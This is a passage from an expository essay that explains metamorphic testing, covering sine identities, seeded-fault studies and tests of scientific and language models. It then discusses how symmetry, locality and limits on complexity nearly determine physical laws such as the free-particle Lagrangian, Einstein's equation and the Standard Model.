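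T. Y. Chen, S. C. Cheung and S. M. Yiu proposed metamorphic testing as a remedy in a 1998 technical report. Segura, Fraser and colleagues (2016), in *A Survey on Metamorphic Testing*, point out that earlier researchers had already checked numerical programs against mathematical identities. Metamorphic testing extends this to any required relation among the outputs for several related inputs, which is called a metamorphic relation. Take a program that finds the shortest route between two places on a map of two-way roads:

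1. Identify a relation that the correct program must satisfy. Here, swapping the start and the destination must not change the length of the route.
2. Choose a source input, for example at random: the route from A to B.
3. Use the relation to construct a follow-up input: the route from B to A.
4. Run the program on both.
5. Compare the outputs. If the lengths are 12 km and 13 km, the program has a fault.

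If the two lengths differ, the tester doesn't learn which is wrong. If both lengths are 12 km, the program passes, even if the shortest route is 11 km. Once someone has written the relation, a computer can check it on millions of random inputs.

Robustness, monotonicity and invariance are all metamorphic relations, but a metamorphic test, unlike a verifier's proof, covers only the inputs that someone ran.

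### Which functions behave like sine?

The standard example is a program that computes sines. A tester who doesn't know whether sin 12 is −0.5366 can still check that the program returns the same value for 12 and π − 12, because sin *x* = sin(π − *x*).

Suppose a faulty program returns 0.9 sin *x*. It gives −0.483 for both inputs and passes. It also passes tests of oddness, *f*(−*x*) = −*f*(*x*), and of periodicity, *f*(*x* + 2π) = *f*(*x*). It even satisfies the more demanding equation

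$$f(x+y)\,f(x-y)=f(x)^2-f(y)^2.$$

Multiplying *f* by 0.9 multiplies each side by 0.81, so the two sides stay equal. For *x* = 1 and *y* = 0.5, both sides are 0.387 instead of the true sine's 0.478.

The table compares several functions on these relations and on two anchor values, meaning right answers that the tester already knows.

| Function | Reflection, oddness and periodicity | Product equation | Slope 1 at zero | *f*(π/2) = 1 |
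|---|---|---|---|---|
| sin *x* | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 0.9 sin *x* | yes | yes | no | no |
| 0 | yes | yes | no | no |
| *x* | only oddness | yes | yes | no |
| sin(3*x*)/3 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| −sin 3*x* | yes | yes | no | yes |

Only the sine passes every test in the table, and no other continuous function can. Setting *x* = *y* = 0 in the product equation gives *f*(0) = 0. If *f* is smooth, differentiating twice with respect to *y* and then setting *y* = 0 gives

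$$f(x)f''(x)-f'(x)^2=-f'(0)^2.$$

Differentiating this with respect to *x* gives *f f*‴ = *f*′*f*″, so *f*″/*f* is constant. The functions with this property that are zero at zero are the multiples of sin *kx*, of *x* and of sinh *kx*. Mathematicians have shown that every continuous solution is one of these, so assuming smoothness excludes no continuous solutions.

If the slope at zero must be 1, the remaining solutions are sin(*kx*)/*k*, *x* and sinh(*kx*)/*k*. The last two are at least 1.57 at π/2, so requiring a value of 1 there rules them out. It also forces *k* = 1 in the first, because sin(*k*π/2)/*k* is above 1 when *k* is smaller than 1 and below 1 when *k* is larger. The product equation, continuity and these two anchor values therefore fully specify the sine function.

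The product equation can determine the function because it amounts to a differential equation, *f*″ = λ*f* with an unknown constant λ, and the anchor values fix the constants. Reflection, oddness and periodicity are much weaker. Every sum *a*₁ sin *x* + *a*₃ sin 3*x* + *a*₅ sin 5*x* + … satisfies all three, so any finite number of anchor values still leaves infinitely many possible functions.

Some relations include a known value. If the program also computes cosines, the tester can check that sin² *x* + cos² *x* = 1. If both functions return values that are 10% too small, the sum is 0.81, and the test exposes the error. For a simulation, a manufactured solution gives known answers at every grid point.

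### Relations against seeded faults

A few relations may be enough to find an ordinary coding mistake. In *How Effectively does Metamorphic Testing Alleviate the Oracle Problem?*, Liu, Kuo and colleagues (2014) taught metamorphic testing to computer science students in three hours. The students then had 90 minutes per program to write down relations for up to two of five Java programs. Together they found 99 different valid relations.

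The researchers used a tool to make 4,733 faulty copies of the programs, each with one small change, such as a different arithmetic operator. They then tested each copy on about 1,000 inputs and counted the faults found in three ways: by crashes alone ($n_{\text{crash}}$), by crashes or violated relations ($n_{\text{rel}}$), and by crashes or differences from the correct program's output ($n_{\text{oracle}}$). Their score is

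$$M=\frac{n_{\text{rel}}-n_{\text{crash}}}{n_{\text{oracle}}-n_{\text{crash}}}.$$

A score of 0 means that the relations added nothing to watching for crashes, and 1 means that they found as many faults as the oracle.

| Program | Seeded faults | Relations found | Score with all relations | Average number of relations for 90% of the oracle's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 698 | 16 | 0.96 | 5 |
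| Simplifying a finite automaton | 1,660 | 16 | 1.03 | 4 |
| Packing several knapsacks | 1,905 | 27 | 1.02 | 4 |
| Multiplying sparse matrices | 212 | 22 | 1.18 | 3 |
| Covering a set with few subsets | 258 | 18 | 1.00 | 6 |

A valid relation can't expose a fault that the oracle misses on the same inputs, because a violation means at least one output is wrong. The scores above 1 arose because the follow-up inputs differed from the oracle's random inputs.

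Relations about different aspects of a program worked better together than similar ones. Four assessors grouped the relations by similarity. Overall, picking relations from different groups detected more faults than picking the same number at random, although the average improvement was statistically significant for only three of the five programs.

The students' relations also exposed three real faults in the original code. For example, one line in the knapsack program added up the items' weights instead of their profits.

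Liu and colleagues explain the result with polynomials. If the correct program computes one polynomial and a faulty program a slightly different one, the two agree at only a few points, so a few random checks will almost certainly reveal the fault. They treat each check as analogous to a relation, but it compares the output with a known right answer, so it uses an anchor value. Suppose the correct function is *x*² and the program computes 0.9*x*². The program satisfies the relations *f*(−*x*) = *f*(*x*) and *f*(2*x*) = 4*f*(*x*) for every input, but a single known value at any point except zero exposes the fault.

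The students' relations probably did well because changing a single operator usually disturbs a calculation irregularly and seldom turns the right answer into an exact multiple of itself. This explanation assumes that a faulty program is close to a correct one, which testers call the competent programmer hypothesis.

### Errors that come from data

A network can compute the wrong function without any coding mistake. If an engineer trains a network on sines measured by an instrument that reads 10% low, the network learns approximately 0.9 sin *x* and satisfies the sine relations about as well as a network trained on correct data. The faults in the 2014 experiment were slips in otherwise correct code, so its results don't apply to errors in the data, which can preserve every relation.

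Learned functions also rarely satisfy an equality exactly. If a network's output is always within 0.01 of the true sine, its values at *x* and π − *x* can differ by up to 0.02. A tester who demands equality would reject this network, and one who allows a difference of 0.05 would accept much less accurate ones. So testers must choose a tolerance, as they choose a radius for local robustness.

### Scientific programs and classifiers

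Metamorphic testing suits scientific software because scientists often know how a result should change when the input changes, without knowing the result itself. For example, a bioinformatics program may search a genome for places that match a short piece of DNA. If the user allows more mismatches, the program should still return every match it found before. In 2009, Chen and colleagues used metamorphic tests to find a real fault in a bioinformatics program.

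Some researchers predict suitable relations from a program's structure. Upulee Kanewala and James Bieman trained a classifier on the control flow of 48 numerical functions, such as averages and distances, and used it to pick likely relations from a fixed list. These relations exposed most of the faults that the researchers had deliberately introduced, according to *Metamorphic Relation Generation* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024).

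Climate models are harder to test in this way. On an idealised planet covered by ocean, with sunlight averaged over the day, moving the initial weather 30 degrees east should move the results 30 degrees east. But weather is chaotic, so rounding differences soon make the two runs diverge, and modellers have to compare long-term averages, where a small fault can go unnoticed. Other relations are loose. Models that predict 2 degrees and 5 degrees of warming from doubled carbon dioxide both satisfy "more carbon dioxide means more warming".

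Early tests of machine learning checked the learning program rather than what it had learned. In 2008 Christian Murphy and colleagues listed changes to the data, such as reordering it or multiplying it by a constant, that should have a predictable effect on the output. A nearest-neighbour classifier gives a new case the most common label among the most similar training cases, so reordering the training cases should not change its answer unless there are ties. A violation suggests a coding fault, but a correctly written classifier can pass and still give wrong labels because it uses the wrong features.

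Relations detect fewer faults in classifiers than in the five Java programs. *NOETHER* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Saha and Kanewala found that existing relations caught 14.8% of 709 seeded faults in supervised classifiers. The two results come from different programs and relations, so the gap doesn't measure how much harder classifiers are to test.

### Language models

Language models have a severe oracle problem because many different answers to a question can be acceptable. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reviews 93 studies that test language models with relations or use the models to produce relations. In its example, a program labels sentences as positive, neutral or negative, and replacing "The movie is good" with "The movie is excellent" should not change the label. A program that wrongly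 labels both sentences negative would still pass this test.

The largest set of results comes from a group in Auckland. *From Untestable to Testable* (Terragni, 2026) reports that the group collected 191 relations from the research literature on language processing, implemented 36 of them, and ran about 560,000 tests on GPT-4, LLaMA 3 and Hermes-2. The outputs violated the relation in 18% of tests on average, and in as many as 80% for some relations. These models were already old in 2026, so the rates may not hold for current ones.

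The researchers checked 937 violations by hand and found that only about 62% were real errors. If those were typical, about 11% of all tests exposed a real error and 7% were false alarms. Some false alarms arose because a paraphrase or misspelling had changed the meaning. In others, two differently worded answers were both acceptable, but the program that compared them judged them to be different.

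Chance can cause further violations. Zheng and colleagues note that a language model can give different answers to the same prompt even when its settings are meant to prevent this. A tester can measure this effect by running each unchanged prompt twice and comparing the answers.

Some relations require the answer to change. If a text states that company A bought company B, swapping the names should reverse the relation the model extracts. This rules out a model that always gives the same answer. But a model that always mistakes the buyer for the company bought would also reverse its answer and pass, although one labelled example would expose the error. Similarly, a model that has learned a false date for a historical event may pass a paraphrase test by giving that date for every wording of the question.

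### Screening relations for a fluid-flow surrogate

A relation that a correct program can violate is invalid, and testing with it produces false alarms. Students in the 2014 experiment proposed 110 different relations, of which 11 were invalid. A trainer could usually spot an invalid relation in less than a minute. Invalid relations are harder to spot when they depend on the physics of a particular problem.

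The team behind *NOETHER* addressed this for surrogate models in Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-Validity-Gated Metamorphic Testing of Scientific ML Surrogates*. Before using a relation, they check four conditions:

- There is a physical or software reason for the relation.
- The test case meets the relation's preconditions.
- After the transformation, the boundaries and outputs still correspond to the original ones.
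- The tolerance is larger than the numerical error of the measurement itself.

The tested networks predict how a fluid flows past a cylinder, or past a wing section at high speed. Both types work on a mesh, a set of connected points that covers the space around the object.

| Relation | Flow past a cylinder | Flow past a wing section |
|---|---|---|
| Renumbering the mesh points changes nothing | valid; the network passes | valid; the network passes |
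| A mirrored flow gives a mirrored prediction | valid only on a symmetric mesh, where the network fails | invalid, because the air meets the wing at an angle |
| As much fluid leaves each small region as enters it | valid, but the mesh is too coarse to test it | invalid, because the air's density varies |

For the cylinder, the network's median error over one time step was only 2.2%, but it failed the mirror test. On the original mesh, its prediction for a mirrored flow differed from the mirror image of its prediction for the original flow by a median of 74%. Some of that difference may come from the mesh, since the cylinder is slightly off-centre, so the researchers built a symmetric mesh, where the difference was 110%. That mesh has no cylinder and is unlike the training data, so the result shows that the network hasn't learned the symmetry in general, but not how large the error is in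 ordinary use.

On the coarse mesh, even the solver's own flow appeared to gain or lose fluid, so the researchers tested the third relation by checking that the network's apparent gain or loss was no more than 1.5 times the solver's. The network passed, but this check requires the solver's output for the same case, the kind of oracle that metamorphic testing is meant to avoid.

Li and colleagues then planted ten faults in the pipeline around the cylinder network, and their relations caught five. That rate means little, because there were only ten faults and the researchers chose them. The five missed faults are more informative. They multiplied the network's predicted change in the flow by 1.1, 1.25, 1.5, 2 or 4, and the relations missed them much as the sine relations alone would miss 0.9 sin *x*. A comparison with a few solver outputs would presumably be enough to catch the fourfold error.

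Another fault set the predicted sideways component to zero. When it affected up to 99% of the mesh points, the tests caught it on every version of the network. The fault picked points by number, so renumbering them changed the result. When it affected every point, the tests missed it, because a component that is zero everywhere is unaffected by renumbering and is its own mirror image. The researchers conclude that tests based on a set of relations can miss a fault that has the same invariances as the relations.

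They also asked three language models to propose relations. Of 25 proposals, a panel of models kept 4, downgraded 2, rejected 13 and deferred 6 for lack of evidence. In another trial, a panel judged 7 of 8 proposals valid, but its members agreed with each other little more than chance would predict. An expert is therefore still needed for now, even with models as judges.

### Deriving relations from algebra

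Most testers find relations by experience, so nobody knows which ones they have missed. *NOETHER* addresses this problem with a framework in which an expert lists the mathematical operations that matter for a family of programs and sorts them into eight types of structure, such as symmetry, order and limits. An algorithm then turns each structure into a class of relations. For example, a symmetry yields a relation like reflection for the sine, and an order yields monotonicity.

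The team proves that the algorithm finds every class of relation that its translation rules can reach, and they acknowledge that this follows from how they defined the set. They also show that the algorithm doesn't find every property that can be stated with the listed operations, which would be a more useful guarantee. One counterexample concerns control rods, which absorb neutrons in a nuclear reactor. Inserting two groups of rods together has a different effect from the sum of their separate effects. The listed operations can express this property, but the translation rules can't produce it.

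The framework has the advantage that it can identify some blind spots in advance. The researchers predicted that relations based on limits would miss faults that preserve how outputs respond to rescaling, and they report that this held for programs within the framework's scope. They also say that the eight structures don't cover agreement with correct labels. In their tests, relations from the framework caught none of the faults that reversed the sign of a classifier's training loss. The algebra doesn't supply the anchor values that labels provide. The researchers don't claim that the framework finds more faults on average than existing automated methods.

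### How much testing is enough?

Testers usually measure how thorough their tests are by the share of the program's statements that the tests run, which ignores how many relations the tests check. *Test Adequacy for Metamorphic Testing* (Fu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) proposes a measure that counts both. A statement gets full credit if some input that runs it takes part in tests of at least *k* different relations, and partial credit for fewer. The score is the average credit over all statements.

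In the paper's example, a program has eight statements and *k* is 3. The best input for one statement takes part in two relations, so that statement scores 2/3. Four other statements score 2/3, two score 1/3, and one scores 0 because no input runs it. The average is 1/2, but the paper gives 11/24 because of an error in one term.

In experiments on seven programs, test sets with higher scores usually detected more seeded faults. But a test set with a full score can still miss some kinds of fault. The example program computes sines and cosines, and the five relations include periodicity, oddness and sin² *x* + cos² *x* = 1. With *k* = 2, a tester could earn a full score without using the last relation. A program whose sines and cosines were all 10% too small would then pass every test.

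Whether the relations differ in the errors they can miss matters more than how many are available. Fu and colleagues used a systematic method to identify between 142 and 25,168 relations per program, but three to six were usually enough in the 2014 experiment.

Counting the statements that tests execute is also of little use for an ordinary neural network. Nearly every input leads to the same multiplications and additions, so a single test can cover all the code. Testers need another way to choose inputs, for example by testing each kind of case they expect in use.

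## Why do symmetry and locality nearly determine some physical laws?

The product equation for sines left a small family of functions, and two known values picked out one of them. Physicists can derive some laws of nature in a similar way. They list properties that the law must have, show that very few candidates have them all, and measure the remaining constants.

### The free particle

A free particle is one on which no force acts. Physicists describe it by a Lagrangian, a function *L* of its position, velocity and time. Adding up *L* over time along a possible path gives the action of that path, and between two given points the particle takes the path with the least action. Finding the law of motion therefore means finding *L*. Landau and Lifshitz (1976), in *Mechanics*, do this in four steps:

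1. Experience shows that positions and velocities at one moment determine the later motion, so *L* doesn't depend on acceleration.
2. Space is the same everywhere and time is the same at every moment, so *L* depends only on the velocity **v**.
3. Space is the same in all directions, so *L* depends only on *v*², the square of the speed.
4. The laws are the same for any two observers who move at a constant velocity relative to each other. This is Galileo's principle of relativity.

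For the last step, suppose a second observer measures every velocity as larger by a tiny amount **ε**. To first order, *L* becomes

$$L(v^2)+2\,\frac{dL}{d(v^2)}\,\mathbf v\cdot\boldsymbol\varepsilon.$$

The extra term must not affect the motion. It has no effect if it is the rate of change of some function of position and time, because it then adds the same amount to the action of every path between the same endpoints. Since **v**·**ε** is the rate of change of **r**·**ε**, where **r** is the position, the extra term is harmless when *dL*/*d*(*v*²) is constant, and only then. So

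$$L=\tfrac12 m v^2,$$

and the one remaining constant, *m*, is the mass. Landau and Lifshitz add that it cannot be negative, because a particle could then lower its action without limit by racing back and forth, and no path would have the least action.

We can see what step 4 excludes by comparing *L* = *v*² with *L* = *v*⁴ for a particle that covers 2 metres in 2 seconds. It can move steadily at 1 metre per second, or move at 2 metres per second for one second and then rest. The second observer in the table measures every velocity as 1 metre per second higher.

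| Lagrangian | Observer | Action, steady path | Action, uneven path | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *v*² | first | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| *v*² | second | 8 | 10 | 2 |
| *v*⁴ | first | 2 | 16 | 14 |
| *v*⁴ | second | 32 | 82 | 50 |

With *v*² both observers find the same difference in action between the paths, but with *v*⁴ they don't. The steady path has the smaller action in every row, so a free particle would move the same way under either Lagrangian. The fourth power would be noticeable only when a force acts. A given force would then accelerate a fast particle less than a slow one, so the two observers would need different laws. The derivation therefore depends on Galileo's principle holding for interacting particles as well as free ones.

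### Gaps in the derivation

*Relativistic mass and modern physics* (Silagadze, 2011) calls the argument "only half true". Step 4 lets *L* change by a term that doesn't affect the motion when the observer changes, but steps 2 and 3 don't allow such a term when someone shifts or rotates the coordinates. For example, *L* = ½*m*|**v** − **r**/*t*|² depends on position and time, but it differs from ½*mv*² only by a term that doesn't affect the motion.

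If harmless terms are allowed throughout, the premises might admit a law that really is different. Lévy-Leblond (1969), in *Group-Theoretical Foundations of Classical Mechanics*, worked out when this happens. In three dimensions of space it doesn't, and the mass is still the only constant. With one dimension of space, the same premises also allow

$$L=\tfrac12 m v^2+f x,$$

which describes a particle pushed by a constant force *f*. Moving the origin only adds a constant to *L*. In three dimensions a constant force would single out a direction, which step 3 forbids, but a line has no rotations. Lévy-Leblond notes that requiring mirror symmetry would remove the force.

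Allowing no harmless terms would be too strict. *Hidden invariance of the free classical particle* shows that the only Lagrangian that stays exactly the same for all of Galileo's observers is a constant. Every path would then have the same action, so the particle would have no law of motion. A constant function also met the symmetry requirement for the lender's score.

Each premise excludes other possible laws:

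| Premise dropped | Example of a law that becomes possible |
|---|---|
| No dependence on acceleration | ½*mv*² + λ*a*², with *a* the acceleration and λ a new constant |
| Space is the same in all directions | ½*mv*² + **F**·**r**, a constant force in a fixed direction |
| Galileo's principle | any function of the speed, such as *v*⁴ |

Replacing Galileo's principle with Einstein's special relativity, in which all observers measure the same speed of light *c*, gives a different law. In Landau and Lifshitz's argument for this case, as Silagadze recounts it, the action can be built from only one quantity that all observers agree on and that involves nothing beyond velocities. The result is

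$$L=-mc^2\sqrt{1-v^2/c^2},$$

again with one constant. At a tenth of the speed of light, and apart from the constant −*mc*², this differs from ½*mv*² by only about 0.25%.

The symmetries determine much less about particles that interact. Landau and Lifshitz subtract a potential energy *U* from the Lagrangian, a function of the particles' positions that they say depends on the nature of the interaction. For two particles, the symmetries require *U* to depend only on the distance between them, so it is a function of one variable instead of six. The potential energies of a spring and of the gravity between two planets both meet this requirement, and so does any other function of the distance.

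### Lovelock's theorem

General relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, goes further than this because it determines how gravity depends on matter almost completely. It describes gravity as the curvature of spacetime. The metric, written $g_{ab}$, is a set of ten numbers at each point from which one can calculate distances and times. Einstein's equation, in units where *c* = 1, is

$$G_{ab}+\Lambda g_{ab}=8\pi G\,T_{ab}.$$

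On the left, the Einstein tensor $G_{ab}$ measures curvature and contains second derivatives of the metric, and Λ is the cosmological constant. On the right, $T_{ab}$ describes the energy and momentum of matter, and *G* is Newton's gravitational constant.

David Lovelock proved in the early 1970s that hardly anything else could stand on the left. As Curiel (2016) states the theorem in *A Simple Proof of the Uniqueness of the Einstein Field Equation*, let $\Theta_{ab}$ be a tensor in four-dimensional spacetime that depends only on the metric and its first and second derivatives, and let its divergence be zero. Then

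$$\Theta_{ab}=r\,G_{ab}+q\,g_{ab},$$

where *r* and *q* are constants. A tensor is a quantity whose components change with the coordinates in such a way that an equation between tensors holds in every coordinate system if it holds in one. Zero divergence matches the fact that matter neither gains nor loses energy and momentum locally. Setting $\Theta_{ab}$ equal to $T_{ab}$ gives Einstein's equation, with *r* = 1/(8π*G*) and *q* = Λ/(8π*G*), and physicists have to measure both constants.

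*Testing General Relativity in Cosmology* (Ishak, 2018) traces uniqueness results from decades before Lovelock's to Vermeil, Weyl and Cartan. According to *Lovelock's theorem revisited* (2010), the classical version assumed that the second derivatives enter linearly. Some textbooks still list linearity and the symmetry of the tensor ($\Theta_{ab}=\Theta_{ba}$) as premises, although *A Unified Approach to Geometric Modifications of Gravity* (2024) points out that both follow from the other premises in four dimensions.

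Physicists looking for alternatives to general relativity use the theorem's premises as a list of starting points, since any alternative must break at least one of them.

| Premise | What becomes possible without it |
|---|---|
| The metric is the only field | Theories with extra fields, such as Brans–Dicke gravity, which adds one number at each point |
| No derivatives above the second | Equations with third or fourth derivatives of the metric |
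| Spacetime has four dimensions | Further tensors in five or more dimensions |
| The tensor at a point depends on the metric only at and around that point | Non-local theories, where distant regions contribute directly |
| The metric alone determines the geometry | Theories with a more general geometry |
| The divergence is zero | Equations that no longer guarantee local conservation of energy and momentum |
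| The equations have the same form in all coordinates | Theories with a preferred state of motion |

Dropping the second premise in the table amounts to dropping the first because, as *Testing General Relativity with Present and Future Astrophysical Observations* (2015) notes, equations with higher derivatives can always be rewritten as second-order equations with extra fields. Dropping either premise tends to make a theory unstable, and nobody has detected such fields. The limit on derivatives, like step 1 for the free particle, is meant to keep the starting data to positions and velocities, as *The Dynamics of Shape* (2011) explains.

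The result depends on the number of dimensions. In five or more, Cornelius Lanczos's tensor, which is quadratic in the second derivatives of the metric, also has zero divergence. *Would Two Dimensions be World Enough for Spacetime?* (2017) discusses the two-dimensional case, where the Einstein tensor is zero for every metric, so without a cosmological constant Einstein's equation would require spacetime to contain no matter.

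Curiel replaces two of the premises with the requirement that the tensor stay the same when the whole metric is multiplied by a constant, which amounts to a change of units. Doubling the metric leaves the Einstein tensor unchanged but doubles the term *q* $g_{ab}$, so the requirement excludes the cosmological term, which then has to count as a form of matter or energy. A term with four derivatives would halve, because it needs an extra factor of the inverse metric. Curiel concludes that only multiples of the Einstein tensor qualify, in any number of dimensions, without assuming that the tensor has at most second derivatives. His definitions also require the tensor to vary smoothly even where spacetime is flat. Otherwise one could divide one curvature term by another, which would cancel the scaling and admit more candidates.

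The theorem leaves the right-hand side of the equation open, so it doesn't determine what matter exists or how it behaves. The 2015 review also notes that the usual reading assumes $T_{ab}$ enters the equation linearly.

### Counting the Standard Model's constants

The Standard Model describes the known elementary particles and all the forces between them except gravity. Its Lagrangian is a sum of terms, each a product of fields and their derivatives at a single point. Physicists construct it from a list of fields (for quarks, leptons, the Higgs boson and the particles that carry forces) and a gauge symmetry, an invariance under certain changes to the fields that can differ from point to point.

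Physicists sort the terms by dimension, which counts powers of energy. A Higgs or force field contributes 1, a quark or lepton field 3/2, and each derivative 1. If they keep every term that the symmetry allows up to dimension 4, the usual count is 19 constants:

- three strengths for the forces
- two numbers for the Higgs field
- nine masses, for six quarks and three charged leptons
- four numbers that describe how quarks of different generations mix
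- one angle in the theory of the strong force

This count treats neutrinos as massless. More than half of the constants are masses and mixing numbers. Symmetry allows the terms that contain them but doesn't determine their values. Symmetry also doesn't explain why quarks and leptons come in three generations, a number physicists know from experiment.

The number of constants grows quickly beyond dimension 4. The table's counts come from *Dimension-8 Operators in the Standard Model Effective Field Theory* (2020), except the counts of 59 and 4 kinds of term, which come from *Dimension-Six Terms in the Standard Model Lagrangian* (Grzadkowski, Iskrzyński and colleagues, 2010).

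| Dimension | Terms that the gauge symmetry allows | Independent constants for three generations |
|---|---|---|
| up to 4 | the Standard Model | 19 |
| 5 | 1 kind, which violates lepton number | – |
| 6 | 59 kinds that conserve baryon number | 2,499 |
| 6 | 4 kinds that violate baryon number | 546 |

Baryon number is the number of quarks minus the number of antiquarks, divided by three, and lepton number is the number of leptons minus the number of antileptons. The 59 kinds of term have 2,499 constants mainly because quarks and leptons come in three generations. Twenty-five of the kinds contain four quark or lepton fields, and each field can belong to any generation, so one kind can have up to 81 versions. With only one generation there would be 76 constants.

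Even listing the allowed terms is difficult. An earlier classification by Buchmüller and Wyler had 80 kinds that conserve baryon number, but Grzadkowski and colleagues found that some were redundant because they could be rewritten in terms of others. To make the 2,499 manageable, researchers add assumptions. For example, *Higgs Effective Field Theories* (2016) describes the assumption that all differences between generations come from the couplings that already produce the particles' masses. Such an assumption is another partial specification, but it may be false.

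### Weinberg on the terms left out

Steven Weinberg, one of the physicists behind the Standard Model, changed his mind about the cut-off at dimension 4. In a 1996 talk, *What is Quantum Field Theory, and What Did We Think It Is?*, he recalls being attracted in the 1970s to renormalisability, the requirement that a finite number of constants can absorb all the infinities in a calculation. Renormalisability excludes terms above dimension 4, and he saw it as a rational criterion of simplicity. For example, when Paul Dirac wrote his equation for the electron in 1928, he could have added a term that gave the electron an arbitrary magnetic strength. Renormalisability forbids that term, so it explained why Dirac's simpler equation worked.

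Weinberg later concluded that physicists have no right to assume such simplicity. In an effective field theory, they include every term that the symmetries allow, and the complicated ones turn out to have small effects. If *M* is the energy at which new physics appears, a term of dimension *d* has a relative effect of roughly

$$\left(\frac{E}{M}\right)^{d-4}$$

in a process at energy *E*. Weinberg puts *M* for the Standard Model at 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ GeV. At *E* = 1,000 GeV and *M* = 10¹⁵ GeV, a dimension-6 term changes the result by about one part in 10²⁴. If *M* were only 10,000 GeV, the change would be about 1%, which is why particle physicists look for these terms in collider data.

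The same reasoning applies to gravity. Weinberg sees no reason to suppose that the Lagrangian of general relativity lacks terms with more factors of curvature, since their effects would be far too small to notice at energies well below about 10¹⁸ GeV. On this view, Lovelock's limit on derivatives is an approximation that works well wherever astronomers can check it.

Limiting the dimension of the allowed terms can also produce a symmetry that nobody assumed. Every term up to dimension 4 that the Standard Model's gauge symmetry allows also conserves baryon number and lepton number, at least in the approximations physicists normally use. *Baryon Number, Lepton Number, and Operator Dimension in the Standard Model* (2016) calls these accidental symmetries. Weinberg thought it very likely that higher-dimension terms violate both.

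He also offers a reason why effective field theories should work. He argues that, at low enough energies, any quantum theory will look like a quantum field theory if it satisfies special relativity and if distant experiments give uncorrelated results. He calls this a folk theorem because he can't state it precisely or prove it. A stronger version that covers all energies has a counterexample in string theory. *The "Folk Theorem" on Effective Field Theory* (2017) quotes a related claim that the most general Lagrangian with the assumed symmetries gives the most general predictions consistent with those symmetries and a few basic principles. The lack of a proof matters less here than it would for a verifier, because physicists test the predictions against experiments.

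### What does the work?

Symmetry alone leaves infinitely many laws. In all three cases, three further conditions do much of the work.

| | Free particle | Gravity | Standard Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Given ingredients | one particle's position and velocity | the metric | a list of fields |
| Locality | *L* depends on one moment | the tensor at a point depends on the metric there | each term multiplies fields at one point |
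| Limit on complexity | no acceleration | no derivatives above the second | no terms above dimension 4 |
| Constants left | 1 | 2 | 19 |

The limit on complexity does the most to reduce the number of free constants. Without it, the Lagrangian of a free particle can contain any function of the squared acceleration, gravity can contain any power of the curvature, and the Standard Model gains 3,045 constants at dimension 6 alone (2,499 + 546), with more at each later order. But the limit depends on locality and the list of ingredients, because terms can be ranked by complexity, with finitely many at each level, only when a law is a sum of products of known quantities at one point.

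The ranking also makes the remaining freedom matter less. An effective field theory has infinitely many unknown constants, but most have little effect on any process at low energy. The lender had only 7,581 possible monotone rules for five features, yet two of them could disagree about a large share of applicants, and no quantity like *E*/*M* made the disagreement small. Recognising a dog in a photograph also has no short list of known ingredients, so even a symmetry built into the network leaves far more undetermined than it would in physics.

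These premises are also empirical. Landau and Lifshitz appeal to experience when they exclude acceleration from *L*, and the list of fields comes from decades of experiments. If physicists discovered another field, the count of 19 would change, although the method would stay the same.

### Do symmetries govern laws or summarise them?

Eugene Wigner's Nobel lecture, *Events, Laws of Nature, and Invariance Principles* (1963), describes symmetries as relating laws to one another, just as laws relate events. Lévy-Leblond, citing Wigner, calls symmetries "super-laws" that restrict the form of laws physicists don't yet know. He thinks that once the laws are known, symmetries still help physicists understand them and make them look less arbitrary, though he mentions the argument that symmetries are then unnecessary.

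Philosophers disagree about whether the higher-level principles explain anything in their own right, and much of the dispute concerns conservation laws. If *L* doesn't depend on position, a particle's momentum never changes, so the symmetry seems to explain why momentum is conserved. But Lange (2007), in *Laws and meta-laws of nature*, notes that in Hamiltonian mechanics the symmetry can also be derived from the conservation law. The derivation alone therefore can't show which explains the other.

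Lange argues in *Laws and meta-laws of nature* that symmetries can be meta-laws. An ordinary law would still have held if the facts had been different. For example, gravity would have acted in the same way on a ball thrown harder. Similarly, a meta-law would still have held if the ordinary laws had been different. If the symmetry under shifts in space is a meta-law, it would have applied to whatever forces existed, and so it can explain why momentum is conserved. Otherwise, the symmetry is a by-product of each force law happening to be the same everywhere.

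Hicks (2018), in *What Everyone Should Say About Symmetries*, agrees that symmetries explain conservation laws but denies that they are meta-laws, regarding them instead as generalisations about the world, on the same level as other laws. He defends a Humean view, on which laws are the best summary of what happens and don't make anything happen. Duguid (2021), in *Symmetries as Humean Metalaws*, starts from the same view but keeps Wigner's levels, so that a symmetry is a pattern in the laws, just as a law is a pattern in events.

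Others doubt that symmetries and conservation laws correspond closely enough for either account. The abstract of *Are Symmetries Laws of Laws?* (2022) claims that symmetries are neither necessary nor sufficient for conservation laws, and that they guide the search for laws without being requirements on them. A conservation law can hold even when the Lagrangian lacks the matching symmetry. For example, the Lagrangian ½*m*(*v*ₓ² + 2*v*ᵧ²) is not rotationally symmetric, but its free particle still moves in a straight line at constant speed, so its ordinary angular momentum is conserved. *Are Symmetry Principles Meta Laws* discusses a non-standard Lagrangian that the philosopher Smith used as a counterexample of this kind against Lange. The paper concludes that the counterexample fails, but raises a different objection to Lange.

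The dispute matters in practice because a meta-law would also hold for forces that nobody has studied yet, whereas a summary of known laws might not. Until 1956 physicists expected the laws of nature to be the same in a mirror. Experiments that year showed that the weak force, which causes some kinds of radioactive decay, violates this symmetry. According to the biography of Landau in Landau and Lifshitz's book, he at once proposed that the laws stay the same if the mirror also swaps particles and antiparticles. Later experiments found processes that violate this combined symmetry too. Lange could reply that neither symmetry was ever a meta-law, but before the experiments physicists could not have told these symmetries apart from the ones that have held so far.

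## How much does symmetry built into a network or numerical scheme settle?

Physicists use symmetry to work out laws of nature. Engineers also build symmetry and conservation laws into programs that solve a known law or learn an unknown one. These properties usually leave many possible answers, but in a rare case among numerical schemes, two properties together leave almost no choice.

### A weight on a spring

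A weight on a spring has position *q* and momentum *p*. In suitable units, *q* changes at the rate *p* and *p* at the rate −*q*, the energy is (*p*² + *q*²)/2, and one full swing takes 2π. A program simulates the motion in time steps of length *h*. Euler's method computes both changes from the state at the start of the step, which multiplies the energy by 1 + *h*² at every step. With *h* = 0.1, the energy nearly doubles every swing.

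Symplectic Euler differs only in using the new momentum to update the position:

$$p'=p-hq,\qquad q'=q+hp'.$$

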